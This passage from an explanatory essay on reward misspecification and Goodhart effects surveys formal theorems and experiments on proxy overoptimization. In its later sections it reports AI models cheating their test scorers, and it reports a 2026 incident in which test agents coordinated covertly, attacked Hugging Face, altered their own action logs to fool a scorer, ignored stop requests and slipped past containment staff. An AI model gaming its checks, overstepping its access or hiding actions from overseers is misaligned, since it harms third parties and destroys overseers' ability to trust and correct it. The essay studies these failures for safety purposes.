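Suppose the chance that the error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³. The original model then produces an error above 1,000 in one answer in a billion. If training raises this to one in 100, the average score rises by about 15, while the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.22 bits. Larger errors can produce the same rise with less divergence. If errors above a million occur in one answer in 100,000, the average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0004 bits.

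In the second case, 99,999 answers out of 100,000 are just like the original model's, so the penalty barely increases and the average true value stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, the average score can be as high as you like with a KL divergence as small as you like. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 162 bits.

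They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but they prove only that, if the true value is light-tailed, the new model's average true value is no higher than the original's. All the optimisation was therefore wasted, but the theorem neither shows nor rules out that something terrible happened.

They also proved a more encouraging result. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. The problem isn't specific to KL divergence, because under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy and light tails still differ in much the same way when the system picks at random from all answers above some very high score.

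Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 normally. Using it for one answer in 100 would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and would take 19 bits. These results suggest light tails, but a stronger search might still find a much higher score.

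The assumption that errors are independent of true values is more doubtful. Suppose the true values of a large set of options follow a standard normal distribution. The scores are exact, except for mediocre options with a true value between −1 and 1, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but almost all of the very highest scores will belong to mediocre options with large positive errors. Picking the highest-scoring option will therefore usually give a true value of about 1 at best. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and true value may explain why experiments have found quality falling under strong optimisation even though the reward models look light-tailed.

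The theorem about heavy tails proves that bad policies with very high scores exist, but training might not find them. Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the reward, which works well for some tasks but not for others. For example, a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy asked how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain if a very capable system is going to maximise it. They considered only *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. This excludes training a system to imitate what people do, which scores the actions themselves.

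Their definitions are unusual:

- An *uninformed policy* is a way of acting that contains no information about the environment or what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network is an example. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- An *uninformed reward* is an objective that contains no such information, such as an untrained network that gives arbitrary scores to camera images. A superintelligent robot that maximised these scores might rearrange the world to produce strange images, which would probably be terrible for people.
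- A *catastrophe* is an average true reward below a chosen safety threshold. The threshold has to lie between the poor results of maximising an uninformed reward and the better results of an uninformed policy.

So the danger comes from competence. They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. But suppose a very capable agent has the objective of reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Reported outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

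Once people notice this trick, they can change the objective to rule it out. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can patch any particular failure, but they think there are far too many possible failures to list in advance.

Their main theorem uses the *attainability* of an outcome. This is the highest probability with which a system that understands its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. If *a* is the highest attainability of any outcome, then a proxy that avoids catastrophe must satisfy:

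information in the proxy ≥ KL factor ÷ *a*

KL factor = *s* log₂(*s*/*u*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *u*))

Here "information" means the mutual information between the proxy and the true objective, and *s* is the safety threshold. The uninformed level, *u*, is the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation of that reward.

The proof assumes that the system maximises the proxy perfectly and that the designers fix the proxy before the system learns about its environment. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are good.

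### A million towns

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple case in which each outcome is randomly safe or unsafe and randomly attainable or unattainable. An example about restaurants has the same structure. A woman with a severe allergy is about to travel to one of a million towns, and a friend has to write her instructions before either of them knows which town. Only one restaurant in 1,000 is safe for her. The friend knows which ones are safe, but no one can tell from a restaurant's name or menu.

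Identifying a safe restaurant in one town takes about 10 bits. If she only needs an even chance of eating safely, about 4 bits are enough. But advice about one town doesn't help in any other, so the friend has to provide about 4 bits for each of a million towns.

The formula gives the same answer. In this simple case, *u* is the share of outcomes that are safe, which is 0.001. With a safety threshold of 0.5, the KL factor is 0.5 log₂ 500 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.999), or 3.98 bits. Dividing this by an attainability of one in a million gives about 4 million bits. With a million bits, the chance of a safe outcome could be no higher than about 17%.

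Four million bits is half a megabyte, roughly the size of a novel stored as plain text. If the information came from people choosing between two answers, each choice would provide at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million choices. At 30 seconds each, that is about 17 years of full-time work for one person, which a large AI company could easily pay for. The number needed could be much higher, because many choices would repeat information from earlier ones.

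The table gives the minimum for other values, still with a safety threshold of 0.5:

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Attainability one in a million | One in a billion | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 megabytes | 0.5 gigabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 1 in 10¹² | 2.4 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes | 2.4 terabytes |
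| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes | 21 terabytes |
| 1 in 10^1,000,000 | 208 gigabytes | 208 terabytes | 208,000 terabytes |

Making safe outcomes rarer has little effect, because the formula depends on the logarithm of their share. If they become a billion times rarer, from one in 1,000 to one in 10¹², the minimum is less than five times as high. With an attainability of one in a million, the minimum reaches a terabyte only when safe outcomes are as rare as 16 million coin tosses all landing heads. Attainability matters much more, since dividing it by 1,000 multiplies the minimum by 1,000.

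The size of the reward model also sets a limit. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 14 gigabytes of information. With an attainability of one in a billion, it would be too small if safe outcomes were rarer than about one in 10⁶⁸.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. They think the designers would need to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes, in case the first ones were unattainable, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes.

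This estimate seems to confuse the rarity of safe outcomes, which the KL factor depends on, with the length of a complete record. If half of all possible records were safe, pointing to a safe one would take about one bit, however long each record was. The two quantities are close only if almost every detail in the record has to be right.

Safe outcomes could still be extremely rare, because many separate things may have to go right. Ten years of running a grid is 87,600 hours. If each hour of a random record has an even chance of being safe, the chance that the whole record is safe is one in 2^87,600. With an attainability of one in a million, the minimum would then be about 5.5 gigabytes. But nobody would describe a safe grid by listing good ten-year records when they could ask for no blackouts in any hour.

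### Whether one outcome teaches you about another

The friend in the restaurant story could do the same thing if safe restaurants had something in common. "Avoid anywhere that cooks with peanut oil" would cover a million towns in one sentence. The theorem rules out this kind of advice by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent.

Suppose 50 yes-or-no features describe each outcome, and an outcome is safe only if ten particular features all have the right values. About one outcome in 1,000 is safe, as before. But there are only about 10¹³ possible rules of this kind, so about 43 bits are enough to identify the correct one. If the outcomes were instead independent, with an attainability of one in a million, the minimum would be 4 million bits.

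Human preferences are probably somewhere in between. People don't like or dislike outcomes at random, but centuries of moral philosophy haven't produced a short rule that most people accept. A rule can also work well for familiar outcomes and fail for strange ones. "No blackouts in any hour", for example, allows keeping the power on by letting the equipment overheat.

Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and offer a second theorem that partly fixes it. They divide the outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the highest attainability of any group.

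This is like a world of restaurant chains in which every branch of a chain is equally safe, but knowing how safe one chain is doesn't help you predict the safety of another. If a chain has branches in half of all towns, the minimum drops from 4 million bits to 8. The theorem then no longer gives much reason to worry, although 8 bits might not be enough, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

They argue that grouping would hardly help with the coding agent, because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable in the same environments. If similar outcomes were always attainable in the same environments, a whole group would be no easier to reach than a single member. But if each outcome had its own separate one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a group of 10 million would almost always contain at least one the agent could reach, and the minimum would fall to about 4 bits. They offer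 no evidence about which case is closer to the truth, and the size of the bound depends almost entirely on this.

One outcome that is very easy to reach would also be enough to weaken the theorem, because *a* is the *highest* attainability. For example, a capable agent can almost always switch itself off on the first day. The outcomes that could follow would form a group with an attainability near 1 if people valued them all about equally. They would not, since the grid might fail for other reasons, but it is hard to be confident that no large and easily reached group exists.

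Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. That seems too strong. The definitions cover a wide range of objectives, but nobody has shown that human preferences over outcomes are close enough to independent for the large numbers to follow. The theorem seems more useful for identifying what to measure.

### Getting some value from a weaker search

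Their third theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. The system starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from them, as measured by KL divergence. Giving the proxy more weight against this penalty makes the system search harder. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, the theorem guarantees that some choice of proxy and weight gives a better result, on average, than the uninformed policies, provided that some of these policies can turn out to be better than others.

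The proof uses a proxy made up of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. A slight push towards higher proxy scores then favours better policies on average. If the true reward makes up a tenth of the proxy and has a variance of 0.01 among the starting policies, the average true reward initially rises by 0.001 per unit of weight on the proxy, so a weight of 0.1 would raise it by only about 0.0001.

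So the guaranteed benefit may be tiny. The theorem also doesn't provide a way for designers to find the right weight, and too much weight could be disastrous. Quantilisers serve a similar purpose but put a definite limit on the harm, as long as the designers can supply a fairly safe base distribution.

The need for a weak search is compatible with the finding by Kwa and colleagues that even unlimited optimisation is beneficial when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues allow a proxy to contain a little information about every outcome, which can add up to a great deal. For example, a thousandth of a bit about each of a trillion independent outcomes adds up to a billion bits. Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when the total is limited.

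Their other suggestion is to keep updating the proxy after the system has started to learn about its environment. In the restaurant story, the friend would wait until the woman phoned from the town, and would then need to give only about 4 bits of advice instead of 4 million. This works only if the woman calls before she eats.

Another open question is whether the theorems apply to AI systems in ordinary use. Turner argued that such systems may not be pursuing their score. Developers also often stop training early and release a system with its parameters fixed, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

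### Where the harm begins

None of these theorems shows that harm begins at the civilisation baseline. On the website, optimisation becomes harmful when all four scores reach 5, regardless of how capable humanity is. If all four had started at 5, even the first step would have done harm. Kwa and colleagues measure optimisation by KL divergence or by how high a score the system requires, and with heavy-tailed errors the optimisation can be wasted even at a very small divergence. The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes perfect maximisation, so it doesn't establish how much less than perfect would be safe.

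Oddly, the formula implies that a system's ability to steer the world better than humanity doesn't by itself make the problem harder. The more reliably a system can bring about whatever outcome it chooses, the higher the attainability, and the less information the theorem requires. Similarly, if the woman could choose which town to visit, her friend would need to know only one safe restaurant. In this model, the danger comes from a system that is very good at maximising its proxy but can't reliably reach any particular safe outcome.

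Of these results, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition about speed comes closest to comparing a system with people. People can keep benefiting from a flawed proxy if they notice its effects and correct it before the system has changed too much. A system far less capable than civilisation could break that condition, for example by trading shares in milliseconds, while a much more capable system could meet it if it waited for people's approval after each small step.

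## What stronger optimisers have done to their objectives so far (from 2022)

According to the theorems, optimising a flawed proxy can help for a while and then become useless or harmful. This is hard to test because researchers must also measure the true objective, which is usually what people want, and asking people is slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by replacing the people with another reward model.

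### A reward model in place of people

The replacement was a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It compared pairs of answers from a language model, and whichever answer it scored higher counted as better by definition. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model's answers for a high proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

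The researchers tried two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

For both methods they measured a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. Here the KL divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The average gold score, starting from zero, closely followed these curves:

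- Best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α controls how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β controls how soon it starts to fall.

The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the highest score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the peak occurs.) The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, and beyond it the answers are worse than with no optimisation. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

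The table shows the best-of-*n* curve for α = 1 and two invented values of β.

| Answers to choose from | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 2.47 |
| 1 trillion | −0.17 | 2.50 |

The ideal number of answers is about 1,400 when β is 0.2 and about 200 billion when β is 0.1. In the real experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies got bigger, so a bigger proxy could be optimised further before the gold score dropped.

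Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted results well for up to 60,000.

Results for single questions were much messier. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score but a worse gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Most people would probably prefer the sponge. The gold model is only a stand-in for what people want, and the experiment doesn't measure the difference between the two.

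Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score fell, because noise only makes the gains smaller. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal failure. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and then reward answers that are far too long.

A more capable language model did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. This is evidence that a more capable system does not always do more damage to a given objective, though they compared only two sizes.

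The usual safeguard, a penalty for KL divergence, gave no better gold score at a given distance than stopping the training early, although this result may depend on the training settings. Updating the proxy looks more promising. If α and β stayed the same, retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons at each of *k* equal stages would add β*d* ln *k* to the final gain.

### How much more feedback helps

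*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so long answers can't be the whole explanation.

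Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they could not find a simple rule for how much better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

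The value of √(ln *M*) grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, *M*. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.5 to 3.6. The same increase again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 4,000 times as many.

Their experiments clearly rule out gains proportional to *M* or √*M*. They distinguish less clearly between √(ln *M*) and ln *M*. The two fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, but √(ln *M*) fitted better for the larger proxies when the comparisons contained no random errors.

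Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. If σ is the standard deviation of these values, *K* is the KL divergence in nats, and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question, then:

average gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*))

In this model, a stronger search eventually stops helping unless people also provide more feedback. The formula gives a limit on the benefit, but not the amount of harm a search can do once it has used up the feedback.

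### Sudden changes in behaviour

The smooth curves from Gao and colleagues suggest that developers could foresee problems, but an earlier set of experiments is less reassuring. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed objectives for simulations of road traffic, a Covid outbreak, diabetes treatment and the video game Riverraid. They made the systems stronger mainly by giving them larger neural networks.

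In five of the nine cases, stronger systems scored lower on the true objective. In four of those five, the score dropped suddenly because the system had switched to a different strategy.

One of these systems controlled a car joining a motorway. Its designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car join, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road and left it there.

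Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and another is waiting to join. If it joins and slows everyone to 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 km/h. If it never joins, its driver never gets home, but the other cars can do 100 km/h and the average for all 21 is about 95 km/h. Keeping the car off the motorway therefore raises the average speed, which is the proxy.

Not all five failures are this clear. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they chose low cost as the true objective, but many patients would be happy with the result. In four of the nine cases, stronger systems did no harm. In Riverraid, for example, a proxy that rewarded surviving without shooting also led to higher game scores.

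Most of the proxies that failed were strongly correlated with the true objective, so a designer who checked the correlation would have found little wrong. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad systems by comparing their behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted one. Each detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad system as more suspicious than a good one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

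The smooth and sudden results may be compatible. Gao and colleagues averaged over many questions, and the average can fall smoothly even if the answer to an individual question changes suddenly. The average is much less useful when a system makes one big decision, such as how to run a power grid.

### Language models that cheat on their tests

By 2025, language models could program well enough to interfere with the scoring of their own tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. Its program looked up the answer the scorer had already calculated, and it also stopped the scorer from timing it properly.

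METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks were also harder.

Unlike the system in the boat-racing game, o3 had information about what its designers wanted. After o3 planned the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. Even when METR presented a task as real scientific research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks the scenario was obviously artificial.

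People did the same tasks for money and earned more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

METR's tests gave o3 no reward for a high score, so METR takes the cheating as evidence of what earlier training had reinforced. This fits Turner's view that rewards don't necessarily make a system pursue reward. But it also shows that a system can exploit flaws out of something like habit, so Turner's view isn't very comforting.

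Most of this cheating was fairly harmless. The programs usually failed in obvious ways, and o3 openly described what it was doing.

A year later, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements almost useless. This was the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same software. The result depended mostly on how METR scored the runs with cheating:

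| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving out the runs where it cheated removes nearly all the evidence about some of the longest tasks.

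Based on other test results and the general trend, METR thought Sol was not far ahead of the best models of the time. But a time horizon is itself a proxy for what a model can do. If stronger models exploit the tests more often, people will find it harder to tell how strong those models are, and therefore whether one is approaching the civilisation baseline.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed far less of this behaviour, since that model might just have learned to hide it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

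### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But among the 533 already active on the message board before the attack, over 90% took part.

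METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already got the correct hidden text by cheating. Some had read in the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer also checks whether an agent used the intended weakness. They expected to fail this second check, so they looked for clues about how to fool it.

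But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the second check. The agents could have submitted the text they had and passed. Instead, they attacked another company for several days, which didn't improve their scores.

This is odd evidence for premise 3, because the agents found serious security flaws at two companies but missed a much simpler flaw in the objective. A system can evidently do a lot of damage while searching for a higher score, even if it is bad at finding the easiest way to get one.

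The agents also reasoned about the scorer itself, which software that tunes an engine until it passes a test does not do. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had slightly altered the record of their own actions. Whenever they gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

### Why the agents kept going

Agents had no honest way to succeed at many of the tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If no acceptable outcome scores well, a search for high scores can only end in failure or an unacceptable outcome. Designers could remove part of the danger by letting agents report that a task is impossible and rewarding correct reports.

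OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. Its researchers reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that complex forms of cheating became more common as training went on. Training then reinforced them, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test. So the problem probably began with the search that training carries out, and the agents' own search made it much worse.

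Karnofsky's argument about 300 million copies assumed that AI systems would coordinate. These agents coordinated without anyone telling them to. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because it might help the group.

The agents' coordination was far from perfect, though. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to stop, and by 13 July still had no general method of fooling the scorer. Their goals were closely related, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how copies working for competing owners would behave.

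Agents first left messages for each other during training in May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. They closed one route, removed some exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the agents' message board, but agents had a new one running by 8 July. This closely resembles Arbital's "nearest unblocked strategy".

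Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face.

The conditions were unusual. The main model was for internal research only, ran with reduced safeguards and used an enormous amount of reasoning. The test also required hacking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. METR did not assess that claim. It mostly examined a single week, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and let OpenAI remove confidential details.

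Even with these limits, the incident is strong evidence for the weaker version of premise 3, in which the search only has to beat the people checking it. The agents, about 700 of them, were far less capable than humanity. They got past the staff responsible for containing them because those staff had many other things to watch, and some staff didn't know what their colleagues had seen.

### Flaws that people found and fixed

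People often repair flawed objectives before they do much damage. OpenAI says that most reward hacking consists of simple shortcuts, such as looking up the answers on a public website, and that it has invested heavily in finding and patching them.

Developers could train a monitor to catch cheating and penalise the model whenever the monitor catches it. METR warns that this also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. It prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then repair them. OpenAI has found that a model trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheats in ways that are harder to detect.

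AI can also help fix flaws. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten alignment failures they targeted. This is encouraging because more capable AI could help people fix flaws faster as well as find them. But mitigating a failure may only make it rarer, and people can only target failures they already know about.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also good evidence on this side. A shortcut anywhere in it could have ruined it, and the independent checkers found none. People can therefore write an objective that holds up against a strong search, at least in a field where they can specify exactly what they want.

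After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its largest training runs and began building more isolated test environments. It also devoted more computing power to monitoring its models' written reasoning. These measures address problems people had already noticed, and it is hard to know how well they would work against new ones.

### Systems stronger than these

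No system in these cases was close to the civilisation baseline. Gao and colleagues chose from at most 60,000 answers, which is about 16 bits of optimisation, against 33 bits for the crude head count of humanity. They also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. Agents that alter their own records to fool a scorer have probably reached that point.

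Greater capability could make cheating more or less common. A stronger system can solve more tasks honestly, which leaves fewer where cheating is the only way to score, but it can also find more ways to cheat. Only the second effect applies on an impossible task, because no system can solve it honestly.

Even a clear rise from one model to the next would be hard to interpret. Suppose an older model completes a forbidden attack in 6% of test runs and its successor does so in 30%. The newer model might attempt the attack more often, or it might attempt it just as often and succeed more.

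People can also fail to notice cheating. In 2025 METR compared two methods of catching it in runs by an older Claude model, one that checked for suspiciously high scores and one that used an AI monitor. Together they found five cases, two caught by both methods, two by the monitor alone, and one by the score check alone.

If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or 6, so they probably missed about one. This estimate is very rough with so few cases, and it leaves out cheating that is too subtle for either method to detect. A system better than people at finding flaws would be the most likely to cheat that subtly.
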